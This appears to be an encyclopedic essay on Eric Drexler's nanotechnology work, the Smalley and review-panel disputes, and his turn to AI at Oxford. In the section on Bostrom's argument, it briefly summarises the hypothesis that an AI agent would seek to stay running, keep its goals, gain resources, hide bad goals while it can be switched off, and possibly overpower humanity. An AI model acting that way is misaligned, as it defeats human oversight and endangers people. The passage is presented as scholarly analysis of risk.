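# Eric Drexler's Move from Nanotechnology to AI Strategy at Oxford

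## Eric Drexler, atomically precise manufacturing and the Oxford institute

K. Eric Drexler (born 1955) is an American engineer who in the 1980s proposed building large objects with molecule-sized machines, an idea he called nanotechnology. Researchers in other fields soon used the word for their work on coatings, small particles and transistors, and Drexler now calls his proposal atomically precise manufacturing (APM), in which nanoscale machines would guide reactive molecules into exact positions. He came to the University of Oxford in 2011 to work on APM. By 2015 he was publishing on artificial intelligence at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where in 2019 he released a long report on the form that general AI might take.

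### From MIT to *Nanosystems*

Drexler first worked on space. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on how finite resources might halt economic growth, strongly impressed him, and as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) he sought out people who worked on resources beyond the Earth. He joined the physicist Gerard O'Neill's studies of space colonies and wrote a master's thesis on solar sails. In 1979 he came across "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", a talk the physicist Richard Feynman had given twenty years earlier. Feynman had suggested that ordinary machines could build smaller machines, which could build still smaller ones, down towards the scale of molecules.

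Drexler proposed to start instead with the molecular machines that living cells already contain. In *Molecular engineering*, a four-page paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Drexler (1981) matched the parts of a workshop with counterparts in biology: collagen for cables, the rotary motor of a swimming bacterium for motors, and the ribosome (the structure in cells that builds proteins) for a production line. If biochemists learned to design new proteins, he reasoned, they could make protein machines that hold reactive molecules in place. Those machines could use tougher materials to build a second generation that would work without water and at extreme temperatures.

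Drexler argued that designing a protein is a different problem from predicting how a natural one folds. This was his answer to the obvious objection that design looked hopeless because nobody in 1981 could predict how a natural protein chain would fold. Natural selection keeps any protein that folds reliably, whether or not a chemist could have predicted the fold, but an engineer can choose a sequence that folds predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has some 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, and if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, an engineer would still have about 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. By 1988 the prediction problem was still unsolved, but Drexler could point to a protein that chemists had designed from scratch. Its stability was 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of its size.

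That part of the argument has held up well. The step from soft protein machines to hard ones is much less certain. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield who favours the biological route himself, told the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that he could not see how anyone would make the transition but could not rule it out (*Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, 2015).

Drexler took the idea to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which also has a chapter on thinking machines. He predicted there that the new technology would "sweep the world within ten to fifty years", or by 2036 at the latest. Also in 1986, he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a non-profit devoted to the technology. Foresight credits him as co-founder but notes that he is no longer associated with it.

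MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science refused Drexler's plan of study for a doctorate, so he worked through the Media Lab. The university's record of his thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), places it in the Department of Architecture. His advisor was Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky signed the thesis, and joked in *Virtual Molecular Reality* that if he had tried to write a thesis on nanosystems himself, Drexler "would not have signed mine". A revised version came out in 1992 as *Nanosystems*, the technical book on which Drexler's case for APM mostly rests.

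### How a nanofactory would work

Chemists who make molecules in solution have little control over where a reaction happens, because the molecules tumble about and react wherever they meet. If a chemist wants to replace one of a hundred hydrogen atoms on the surface of a large molecule, stirring in a reagent will seldom work. As Drexler pointed out in *Engines of Creation*, a small molecule will seldom react at only one particular place on a large one. A machine could hold the large molecule still and press a reactive molecule against the right spot, so that position alone determines which bond forms. This is called mechanosynthesis. Drexler has called the phrase "atom by atom" a technically inaccurate popularisation, because the machinery guides reactive molecules rather than loose atoms.

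A nanofactory is a box, desktop-sized or larger, full of such machinery, all fixed in place. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle 2004), a book by two advocates of the technology, summarises the example that Drexler worked out in *Nanosystems*. The feedstock is a solution of small organic molecules. At the inlet, binding sites shaped for one kind of molecule pick it out and pass it inside, where other machinery turns the molecules to face the same way. They then enter mills, where belts and rollers carry reactive molecules past a stream of workpieces. Each molecule touches the next workpiece at the same spot and bonds to it. A mill repeats a single operation, as a bottling line does, and a series of mills produces blocks between 0.1 and 1 micrometre across.

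Up to this point the process needs little programming. The variety comes from the next stages, where computer-controlled arms put the blocks together into larger blocks, and larger arms join those. The whole system has ten stages, each with bigger, slower machines than the last. Drexler calls the scheme convergent assembly, and he explained it with a car that robots build from a thousand pieces, each of which smaller robots have built from a thousand smaller pieces. Ten such levels separate the car from molecules. The arithmetic is right, since a thousand to the tenth power is 10³⁰ and a one-tonne car contains something like 10²⁸ atoms.

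A data file determines what the factory makes, as with a 3D printer. Drexler described some limits in *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015*, Open Philanthropy's notes of an interview with him. To run efficiently, each mechanism inside must specialise in particular molecules, so a general-purpose factory needs many kinds of specialised machinery. It could make only what its programming language can specify. It would also need adequate cooling and a good deal of energy, perhaps five or ten times the thermodynamic minimum for the chemistry involved.

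### The figures in *Nanosystems*

*Nanosystems* opens with a list of capabilities that Drexler judged physically possible. Machines would position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom, and each device would perform more than a million operations a second. A system would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (just under three hours), and production systems could double the capital stock, the total of productive equipment, within the same time. The doubling time matters most for economics because eight doublings fit into a day, so one factory could in principle become more than 250 in a day, given enough energy, cooling and feedstock.

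These numbers are calculations, since nobody has built a working nanofactory on which to measure them. Drexler gave Open Philanthropy a simple version of the reasoning. If a conveyor moves at 10 centimetres a second and carries parts one nanometre apart, 100 million parts pass a given point each second, and each can take part in a reaction. Drexler cut that rate to a million operations a second to allow for the rest of the machinery. He estimated that a metre-scale factory working at this lower rate could still make the parts for another like it in about 1,000 seconds.

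Such a calculation depends on each reaction going as planned, millions of times a second, inside a machine that shakes with heat. Drexler made the arms short and thick so that they would be stiff enough for thermal vibration to rarely push a molecule to the wrong site, and he put the achievable error rate at one in a trillion. Experiments have barely begun to test this. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, a sympathetic reading, Rintamaki (2024) found that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, perhaps with lower speeds and strengths than Drexler gives, but that researchers had published only a handful of relevant experiments. In the one he rates most highly, from 2003, a Japanese group used the tip of an atomic force microscope to lift single silicon atoms from a cold silicon surface and put them back. That shows mechanical force can make and break chosen bonds, but it is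 very far from a mill.

Another sympathetic source, the technical paper *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, criticizes the earlier proposals, including Drexler's two books, for lacking the detail needed to estimate how difficult they would be in practice. Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus on whether APM is feasible even in principle, and knew of no accepted proof or refutation.

### Assembler and nanofactory

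Much of the argument about Drexler's work is confused because he described two different machines. One, the assembler of 1986, is tiny and self-contained. In the description that Freitas and Merkle quote at length, it is a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long, a device behind the arm that reads instructions from a molecular tape, and conveyors that bring in molecules. With a computer and spare arms, the whole system might contain 150 million atoms, and Drexler allowed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, a single machine in a bottle of chemicals would have become more than 68 billion. Readers who fear grey goo, the scenario in which self-replicating nanomachines consume the biosphere, have this machine in mind.

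Drexler's 1992 factory design contains no machines that swim freely or copy themselves. He came to think his earlier design was poor engineering. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his first book, Drexler (2006) wrote that further study had shown replicating assemblers to be "needlessly complex and inefficient", and that there was no need to build tiny self-replicating machines.

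The assembler and the factory also differ in what they could make. In a section of *Engines of Creation* headed "Universal Assemblers", Drexler wrote that assemblers would let people build almost anything that natural law allows, though not everything that could exist. Critics, notably the chemist Richard Smalley, took him to mean a machine that could make any object. Drexler claims less for the factory, which would make a wide range of products, chiefly from common elements such as carbon, silicon, oxygen and nitrogen. Showing that a universal assembler is impossible would therefore not rule out the factory, and *Nanosystems* cannot be used to defend every claim in *Engines*.

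Still, the line between assembler and nanofactory is less clear than Drexler's later accounts suggest. A nanofactory can also reproduce, though no single device inside it can do so alone. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a one-kilogram system able to make all its own components would take about an hour to copy itself. They also found a "minimal" assembler, with about 20 million atoms in a volume 100 nanometres on a side, in a late chapter of *Nanosystems* (1992) on routes to the full technology. In a popular book of 1991, Drexler was still using the word "assembler" for the factory's robot arms, so some of the confusion he blames on his critics began with his own vocabulary.

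### Exploratory engineering

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. It means using known physical law to work out what is possible for kinds of machine that no one yet has the tools to build.

His standard example is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer who showed on paper about a century ago that rockets could leave the Earth. A smaller example, from *Engines of Creation*, is a computer made of sliding molecular rods. Mechanical signals travel about 100,000 times slower than electrical ones, but the rods would be so small that signals would have only a millionth as far to go, so the delay would be shorter than in the electronics of 1986. Drexler expected electronic nanocomputers to be faster still, but he used the rods because their behaviour is easier to calculate. A design that works on cautious assumptions gives a minimum for what is possible.

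In *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson called Drexler a hero and judged that little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong. But he objected that the method is a poor guide to timing, because almost nothing can be inferred from physical law about how soon people will build the machines it permits. Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since *Engines*, which would leave one to three centuries to go. He saw no argument in Drexler's writing for the sudden arrival that much of it assumes. He also thought the social reasoning was weak, especially the belief that people made rich by nanotechnology would feel they had enough. That criticism is relevant to Drexler's move from designing machines to strategy.

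### The institute and Bostrom's argument

The Future of Humanity Institute was a research centre in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it in April 2024. Its staff studied existential risks, Bostrom's term for events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The dangers they considered included molecular nanotechnology, engineered pandemics and AI.

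In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that AI could be the gravest of them. He defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and thought the last stage of reaching it might be fast. He reasoned that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the system supplies most of that effort itself, each gain adds to the effort behind the next. If the difficulty stays constant, growth is then exponential or faster.

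Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, even one as pointless as making paperclips. Whatever its final goal, an agent, meaning a system that plans and acts in the world to achieve goals, will usually do better if it stays in operation, keeps its goals unchanged and acquires more resources. People could interfere with all three. The first such system to gain a large enough lead might be able to overpower everyone else, and in one scenario Bostrom sketched, it would use nanofactories to do so. Testing might not reveal bad goals, because an agent that has them has reason to behave well while its makers can still switch it off.

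Bostrom considered alternatives to an agent, such as a system that only answers questions or a tool that only does what its user asks. He doubted that these would remove the danger, since a powerful enough search for solutions might find plans that no one intended. In his AI work, Drexler responds to the book mainly on this point. He disputes that highly capable AI has to be a single agent with large goals of its own.

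Three ideas from Drexler's years in nanotechnology look relevant to that dispute: that machines could take over engineering work, that people can confine powerful machines to set tasks, and that abundance would weaken the reasons for conflict. Which of these did he carry over into his writing on AI? And how did the quarrels over nanotechnology, which had shaped his reputation long before he reached Oxford, affect how people received that writing?

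## The dispute over nanotechnology and the reputation it left

In 1992 Drexler described molecular manufacturing to a US Senate subcommittee. Al Gore, a subcommittee member who became vice-president a few months later, said he could not remember a more interesting panel, according to the weekly newspaper Creative Loafing. In January 2000 President Bill Clinton announced a large federal programme, the National Nanotechnology Initiative. By then most scientists in the field used "nanotechnology" to mean something other than molecular manufacturing, and many regarded the machines Drexler proposed as science fiction.

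### How "nanotechnology" came to mean small-scale materials

Drexler wrote in 2003 that he had introduced the word "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s. He made it famous, but the Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi had coined it in 1974 for very precise machining, according to MIT Technology Review's 1999 profile of Drexler, *Moses of the Nanoworld*.

Laboratory scientists meanwhile found their own ways of working with single atoms. In 1986 two researchers at IBM in Zurich won a Nobel Prize for the scanning tunnelling microscope, which maps the atoms on a surface with a very sharp tip. Four years later an IBM team in California arranged xenon atoms to spell the company's name. In *California Dreamin'*, the historian Patrick McCray writes that the standard history of nanotechnology runs from Feynman's talk through these experiments to Clinton's announcement. Drexler is absent from that history,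 and McCray places him in a different one, among Californian space enthusiasts and software entrepreneurs. He writes that the scientists and officials who planned the federal programme in the late 1990s largely ignored Drexler's contributions.

The change was visible at the Foresight Institute's own conferences. About 150 people came to the first, in 1989, where more than half of the talks dealt with policy, the theory of computation, the effects on society and Drexler's assemblers. In November 1998 there were about 300, more than 120 of them from academic or government laboratories. They came to hear about carbon nanotubes and molecular wires. In an angry lunchtime speech, Drexler told them that there was no controversy over who was right about nanotechnology, and joked that no federal agency had ever refused him a grant, since he had never applied for one. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist,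 told MIT Technology Review that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, declined as real expertise grew. Richard Smalley, who had attended two of the conferences, said Drexler's books had had a tremendous effect on the field but that he was "now almost a bystander".

Federal funding then settled what "nanotechnology" meant. Congress appropriated about $20.9 billion for nanotechnology research from fiscal year 2001 to 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015). The official definition covers the understanding and control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres, where materials have unusual and useful properties. In *New book on Nanoscale Science and Technology*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, Richard Jones called the resulting field a mixed collection of technologies with only their scale in common.

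Drexler's version would also have fitted the definition, but according to *Support for nanobots shrinking* (2003), an item on a military news site, businesses, governments and universities had invested enormous sums in nanotechnology and no sizable amount in his machines. Kevin Ausman, who directed a nanotechnology centre at Smalley's university, said in the item that nobody had even the beginning of a coherent plan to build them. In The New Atlantis (2004), a defender of Drexler replied that lawmakers had Drexler's kind of nanotechnology in mind when they voted for the funding. Gore's remark fits that claim, but one senator's interest is weak evidence of what Congress thought it was funding.

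Drexler blamed the neglect on a "dangerous illusion" that his proposal was infeasible, which he said had held back progress in the US. Jones told Open Philanthropy that progress had been slow mainly because the science is hard, though he agreed that ambitious and uncertain projects have trouble getting funds. He estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field, roughly a tenth of what the federal programme spent in a single year around 2015. The two explanations are compatible. An agency that wants results in a few years has little reason to fund a machine that nobody knows how to start building, whether or not its officials think it is physically possible.

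### The exchange with Smalley

Smalley was a chemist at Rice University who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. He was also a leading advocate of federal funding for nanoscale research. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had published a widely read essay in *Wired* on the dangers of self-replicating machines, and Smalley worried that such fears would turn the public against the whole field.

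In *Scientific American* in September 2001, Smalley raised two objections to assemblers that he called fundamental. The first was the "fat fingers" problem. In a chemical reaction the bonds around the reacting atoms all shift together, so he argued that a machine would have to control every atom in the neighbourhood and would need many manipulator arms. Those arms would also be made of atoms, and they would not all fit in a space about a nanometre across. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom would often bond to the arm carrying it, so the arm could not release it in the right place.

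Drexler and several colleagues answered later that year. They pointed out that many reactions have only two partners, so a machine can fix one to a surface and bring the other to it on a single tip. They agreed that some molecules would stick to a tip, but argued that this does not show that all would. Their best evidence was the ribosome, which makes proteins by bringing molecules together in a set order. If fat and sticky fingers made positional assembly impossible in principle, ribosomes could not work either. This example refutes Smalley's objections as general laws, but it leaves open how many other kinds of molecule a machine could build this way.

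In April 2003 Drexler followed with an open letter accusing Smalley of misrepresenting him in public. He wrote that he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, never handling atoms one by one, and that assemblers "neither have nor need these 'Smalley fingers'". His 1981 paper and *Nanosystems* support him. *Engines of Creation* was less careful and described assemblers that bond atoms, a few at a time, into almost any stable arrangement. In 1999 Ralph Merkle, a director of Foresight, was still telling MIT Technology Review that self-replicating assemblers with robotic arms moving atoms around were the most likely route. Smalley had chosen to attack the weaker version of the idea, which Drexler and Merkle had themselves put forward.

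The American Chemical Society's news magazine published the open letter as the first of four in an exchange that Rudy Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley began his reply by apologising for any offence. He thought Drexler had conceded that fingers would fail, and asked what an assembler would use instead. He accepted that an assembler could do precise chemistry if it used something like an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a particular reaction). But he argued that enzymes work in water, and that a machine limited to them could not make a silicon crystal, steel or almost any of the other materials that modern technology depends on. A machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". He also asked how an assembler would find and replace its own damaged parts.

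Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes or living cells. Its machinery would control where molecules met, he argued, so most unwanted reactions would never begin, and suitably chosen ones would be as reliable as the switching in a computer. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would change the conditions or pick another target. Computers, spare parts and safety margins would deal with breakdowns, and he referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for the details. He also defended the work on strategic grounds, saying that failing to develop the technology in a competitive world would amount to unilateral disarmament.

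Smalley, unsatisfied, replied that pushing two molecules together will usually produce some reaction, but seldom the intended one, because the atoms have to move along a particular path in many dimensions at once. He said he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reactions that would work reliably was anything but "a very, very short list". Later in the letter, the last of the exchange, he described reading essays by Houston schoolchildren, many of whom feared self-replicating robots, and told Drexler that he and the people around him had "scared our children".

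Drexler had the stronger argument about water. Chemists already make diamond, semiconductors and metals from hot gases, and the same methods produce the carbon nanotubes that Smalley studied. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004) records that Drexler wrote to the magazine in June 2004 that he had heard of scientists who accepted Smalley's conclusions, but of none who would endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. This also simplified Smalley's position. In his final letter, Smalley argued more narrowly that precise control needs an enzyme-like tool, that such a tool needs some liquid, and that for the enzymes we know the liquid is water.

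Neither Drexler nor Smalley established how long the list of reactions is. To do that, someone would have to demonstrate a set of reactions, each with its tool, position and measured error rate, and show that together they could build a useful machine. Drexler had calculations for some such reactions, and Smalley had an expert's doubt. Drexler also did not explain in detail how engineers would get from the first machines, which would work in solution, to dry ones. He described this as a long engineering project that nobody had yet organised.

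Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, treat the exchange as part of a political process that decided whose research counted as nanotechnology and who could speak for it, with consequences for funding and legislation. They also argue that journalists helped reduce complicated uncertainties to two opposed views. Readers who knew the subject only from these letters would have had to choose between believing that it would bring a revolution and believing that it was impossible, but the physicists who had studied *Nanosystems* most carefully believed neither.

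### The narrower doubts of Jones and Moriarty

Two of those physicists were Jones and Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who moves single atoms with the tips of scanning microscopes. Jones summed up his position in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a 2004 post on the blog Soft Machines. He found no obvious errors in *Nanosystems* and thought its proposals did not obviously break physical laws. He accepted that cells show machines made of single molecules can work, but argued that cells use very different design principles from Drexler's, so their success is poor evidence for tiny gears and bearings.

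Jones objected that the machines would be much harder to build than their supporters believed. Surfaces attract each other strongly at this scale, and Brownian motion, the constant jostling caused by heat, disturbs every moving part. Drexler had allowed for thermal vibration in his calculations, but Jones thought that supporters seriously underestimated both effects, especially for machines meant to run at ordinary temperatures rather than in a very cold vacuum. Many vital components also remained "black boxes", parts to which Drexler gave a function without fully working out a mechanism. Jones also doubted that the benefits would justify the effort, because he expected nanotechnology to matter most in computing, energy and medicine, where the strength of diamond is less important.

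In the comments under the post, Moriarty concentrated on the chemistry of surfaces. When a crystal is cut, the atoms at the new face lose some of their neighbours and often shift to bond with each other, so a tool may meet a different arrangement of atoms from the one inside the crystal. Moriarty thought Drexler had chosen well with hydrogen-coated diamond, one of the few surfaces that keep a simple arrangement with no loose bonds. But he compared the individual reactions to a computer's machine language, the basic instructions on which all other software depends. He saw little point in designing a whole technology based on them before anyone had examined in enough detail whether they would work. He knew of no experiment that had carried out even one step as *Nanosystems* describes it, and of no group that was trying.

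Ten years later his view was much the same. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), notes of an interview for Open Philanthropy, he judged that atomically precise manufacturing was probably feasible in principle for "a relatively narrow subset of materials". He now thought silicon more promising than diamond, because large flat areas with few defects are easier to prepare in silicon. By then, researchers had swapped single atoms of tin and silicon between a microscope tip and a surface, but nobody had built a three-dimensional object while controlling the path of every atom. Moriarty guessed, optimistically, that it might take another 30 years to build a particle a few nanometres across this way, with no means of scaling up the process.

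Moriarty's estimate is probably the closest thing to an answer to Smalley's last question. By his estimate, more reactions would work than Smalley supposed, but probably considerably fewer than Drexler needs, although Drexler also limits the range of materials his factory would use. Open Philanthropy could not tell how much Smalley and Drexler really disagreed on that point.

### Two official reviews

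The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, devoted two pages of a 2004 report on nanotechnology to molecular manufacturing. It reported "no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed publications, and no interest from mainstream science or industry in developing them. As Open Philanthropy noted, those pages cite little more than the exchange with Smalley, one paper that Drexler co-wrote and the opinion of Whitesides. They also describe a machine that could make any object by picking atoms from its surroundings, which is closer to popular accounts of the 1986 assembler than to the later factory.

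Drexler protested in *Engines of Distortion* (2005), a letter to a nanotechnology blog, that the report twice misstated his views and cited publications in which he had said the opposite. He also had a point about the literature, since his open letter to Smalley listed a paper he had published in 1995 in *Philosophical Transactions*, one of the Royal Society's own journals. But the Society's sentence was fair if "evidence" means experiments, because Drexler's papers were theoretical.

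The American review was more thorough. In the exchange with Smalley, Drexler had twice asked for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing. On 3 December 2003, two days after the magazine published the exchange, a new nanotechnology act became law. In it, Congress ordered the National Research Council to study whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible for manufacturing materials and devices, which was a slightly different question. In self-assembly, molecules drift together and form a structure without a machine to place them.

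The committee published its findings in the National Academy of Sciences' *A Matter of Size* (2006). It accepted simple self-assembly, which industry already uses. But self-assembly cannot correct errors, so the chance of a fatal mistake grows with the number of parts. If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a device with a thousand parts will nearly always work, but one with ten million almost never will. Complex products would therefore need more elaborate processes. This led the committee to Drexler's proposal, which it discussed in about four pages.

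The committee wrote that such machinery would need very low error rates, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency to make large products. It acknowledged that Drexler had provided technical arguments for all of these, and it identified no specific flaw in them. But it found them hard to evaluate because so few of the underlying ideas had been demonstrated in experiments. Drexler's work lay outside both mainstream science, which looks for new knowledge, and mainstream engineering, which designs things that people can build fairly soon. The committee suggested that it might belong with Tsiolkovsky's writings on rockets, a comparison Drexler himself likes to make, and with present-day studies of space elevators.

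The committee concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It also could not identify the best path of research. It recommended funding investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations that "link to abstract models and guide long-term vision", and suggested some early studies to test key principles.

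Drexler has since described this outcome more favorably. In a note to *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay in his AI newsletter, AI Prospects, he writes that the committee reviewed an analysis of atomically precise fabrication, "endorsed the soundness of its physical principles, and called for a research program". He adds that political resistance was strong and that people forgot the study.

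The text only partly supports his claim. It comes closest to endorsing his arguments when it says that they "make use of accepted scientific knowledge", which is a judgement about his starting points. An engineer can begin from sound physics and still be wrong about how fast a machine will run or how often it will fail, and the committee would not predict either quantity. Drexler could reasonably say that a national panel had examined his case and found no error of principle, but the panel did not confirm the case, as "endorsed" suggests.

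His claims about research are better supported. The committee wanted experiments connected to the long-term goal, which is far more than the Royal Society had offered. But it also wrote that the existing arguments "do not yet constitute a research strategy or a research plan", and it proposed funding based on investigators' ability to produce demonstrations. In 2003 Drexler had asked for a much bigger, coordinated engineering effort to design a whole system and develop its parts together.

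### The reputation he brought to Oxford

By 2011 many people knew Drexler as the founder of nanotechnology. Even Smalley had helped to spread that view. He told Drexler in 2003 that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own journey in the field, and he used to call himself "a fan of Eric", according to a Caltech article that cites the writer Ed Regis. But Smalley and his colleagues had published their discovery of fullerenes in 1985, a year before the book appeared. Moriarty denied that Drexler had inspired the laboratory science. He wrote that none of the roughly 30 students who had passed through the Nottingham nanoscience group had come because of Drexler, and that most of the scientists he had met at a recent workshop knew nothing of Drexler's work beyond grey goo. It seems fair to call Drexler the originator of molecular manufacturing and of much of the public's interest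 in nanotechnology, though the experiments now called nanotechnology mostly have other origins.

Drexler remained an outsider among chemists, partly because of his associates. Foresight had close ties to cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Drexler sat on the scientific advisory board of a cryonics organisation, and in his 1998 speech he called the absence of cryonics from American health policy a "national disgrace". MIT Technology Review reported that such associations had damaged the institute's reputation among mainstream researchers. By the mid-2000s, Jones was writing on Soft Machines about an "ever-widening gulf" between Drexler's increasingly bitter followers and a contemptuous scientific mainstream.

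Drexler had a much better reputation in computing. The Association of American Publishers named *Nanosystems* the best computer science book of 1992, although its subject was mechanical engineering with molecules. Nils Nilsson, a well-known AI researcher at Stanford, had sponsored Drexler's 1988 course there, and John Walker of the software company Autodesk became a supporter. Christine Peterson told McCray that such people were used to controlling discrete things and loved the idea of doing with atoms what they could already do with bits. Drexler therefore arrived in Oxford with a good reputation in the profession closest to his next subject, despite his poor one among many of the scientists best placed to judge his machines.

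Drexler's central claims were still unresolved. Admirers could point out that nobody had refuted *Nanosystems* in some twenty years, though sceptics could reply that nobody had built what it proposed. Moriarty told GiveWell in 2014 that no one had formally published a comprehensive criticism and that the debate had hardly moved in a decade. According to interview notes that Open Philanthropy quotes, some scholars who study how societies should manage new technologies regarded the quarrel between Drexler and Smalley as a cautionary tale against concentrating on technologies of the distant future.

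## From nanotechnology lectures to AI reports at Oxford, 2011 to 2026

Drexler's work at Oxford began with nanotechnology. On 10 November 2011 he gave a public lecture at the university's Examination Schools on physical law and the future of nanotechnology. It was the inaugural lecture of the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, a new group within the Oxford Martin School, which funds research on large global problems. Nick Bostrom directed the programme and introduced it that evening. Drexler was an Academic Visitor, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Inaugural Lecture* (2011).

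Drexler again took the approach of exploratory engineering. He told the audience that physical law sets the potential of technology, which has therefore never changed, and that a large space of possible machines lies between those limits and what people can build today. He used the ribosome as his working example, and suggested that atomically precise manufacturing could lead to desktop computers with a billion processors and materials 100 times stronger than steel. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The next technological revolution?* (2011), professors of condensed-matter physics, biochemistry, electronics and nanotechnology attended and asked about routes to such machinery, its effect on jobs and its dangers. The school was writing about its own event, so its praise for the discussion is weak evidence. But the guest list suggests that scientists in the fields where Drexler's reputation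 was worst were still willing to listen to him.

### A nanotechnologist among AI researchers

Bostrom's group was already moving towards AI when Drexler arrived. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute for most of its life, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Sandberg (2024) dates the start of the change to a conference in January 2011, ten months before Drexler's lecture. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*. He circulated an early manuscript at the conference. The institute then hired two technical researchers on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012.

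Sandberg writes that Drexler joined the institute in 2011 and credits him with contributions on molecular manufacturing and on engineering and technological systems in general. In May 2012, for example, Drexler took part in a seminar with Bostrom and the physicist David Deutsch on how to analyse the limits of technological progress.

The records differ on whether Drexler was visiting the programme or the institute, but this mattered little in practice. Bostrom directed both, and Sandberg counts the £1.2 million the Oxford Martin School provided for the programme between 2012 and 2014 as part of the institute's funding.

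While at Oxford, Drexler finished *Radical Abundance* (2013), a book on how atomically precise manufacturing could make most goods far cheaper and cleaner to produce. He gave a TEDx talk on the same theme in June 2013 and presented the book at the Oxford Martin School on 22 January 2014. His public lectures in these years were about nanotechnology, although the people around him were turning mainly to AI.

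That change shows in *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, the Oxford Martin School's page looking back on the programme after its grant ended in 2015. The school highlights two pieces of research, a study of which jobs computers might take over and *Superintelligence*, and describes the programme as a leader in the academic study of AI risk. *Radical Abundance* appears only in the list of publications, and Drexler's inaugural lecture only in the list of videos.

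### The first AI talk and report

In October 2014 Drexler was still trying to get an APM research programme started. Nick Beckstead, a research fellow at the institute, interviewed him about how a philanthropist could help. *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) records Drexler's view that misconceptions about APM were widespread and that nobody was coordinating the work. He expected the technology to take a very long time unless both changed, but thought success within ten years would be hard to rule out given enough money and agreement on a route.

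Drexler also described two earlier attempts to win support. He recalled that people had pressed first for the American review of 2006 not to happen and then for it to reach a negative conclusion. He said that its executive summary left out its recommendation of further research. In 2007 a group of sponsors that included Sun Microsystems and the research organisation Battelle had produced a roadmap of the research needed to reach APM. Drexler conceded that it had little visible impact. He thought that it might have had the wrong sponsors and that its recommendations were too diffuse. He wanted a philanthropist to pay for new meetings and a more focused plan.

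Two months later, on 4 December 2014, Drexler gave a talk on AI at the institute. Sandberg suggested that he write a short summary, and the institute published it in April 2015 as a 17-page technical report, *MDL Intelligence Distillation*. ("MDL" stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly one can specify something.) Drexler (2015) proposed compressing an AI system until it keeps the ability to learn but little knowledge of the world. He wrote for people who knew the arguments of *Superintelligence* and began from the situation Bostrom feared, in which AI can improve itself rapidly before anyone knows how to control a superintelligent agent.

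The report was informal. Drexler told readers that he had followed his talk and had not added scholarly citations. Still, it was his first report on AI at the institute, and it gives a firm date for his public entry into the debate there.

### Both subjects at once, 2015 and 2016

Drexler carried on with APM after his AI talk. Seven weeks later, on 23 January 2015, he spoke at length with Open Philanthropy about how nanofactories would work, how long they might take to develop and how governments might control them. Beckstead took part again, this time for the grant-maker, along with its scientific adviser Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic.

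AI came up only briefly. Drexler observed that AI had a technical research agenda for safe development and APM had none. He did not present this as a gap for researchers to fill. In his view, factory-style machinery posed no risk of large unintended physical effects, and preventing people from building dangerous factories was mainly a task for institutions. He also expected APM to speed up AI by making computing much cheaper. He conservatively estimated that it could cut the power needed for a given computation by a factor of about a million.

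Drexler was still lecturing on nanotechnology nine months after the AI report. On 28 January 2016 he spoke at the Oxford Martin School with Sonia Trigueros, who worked on nanoscale carriers for cancer drugs. The school's announcement, *Nanotechnology* (2016), lists him as a Senior Visiting Fellow. By September he was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute and an Oxford Martin Senior Fellow.

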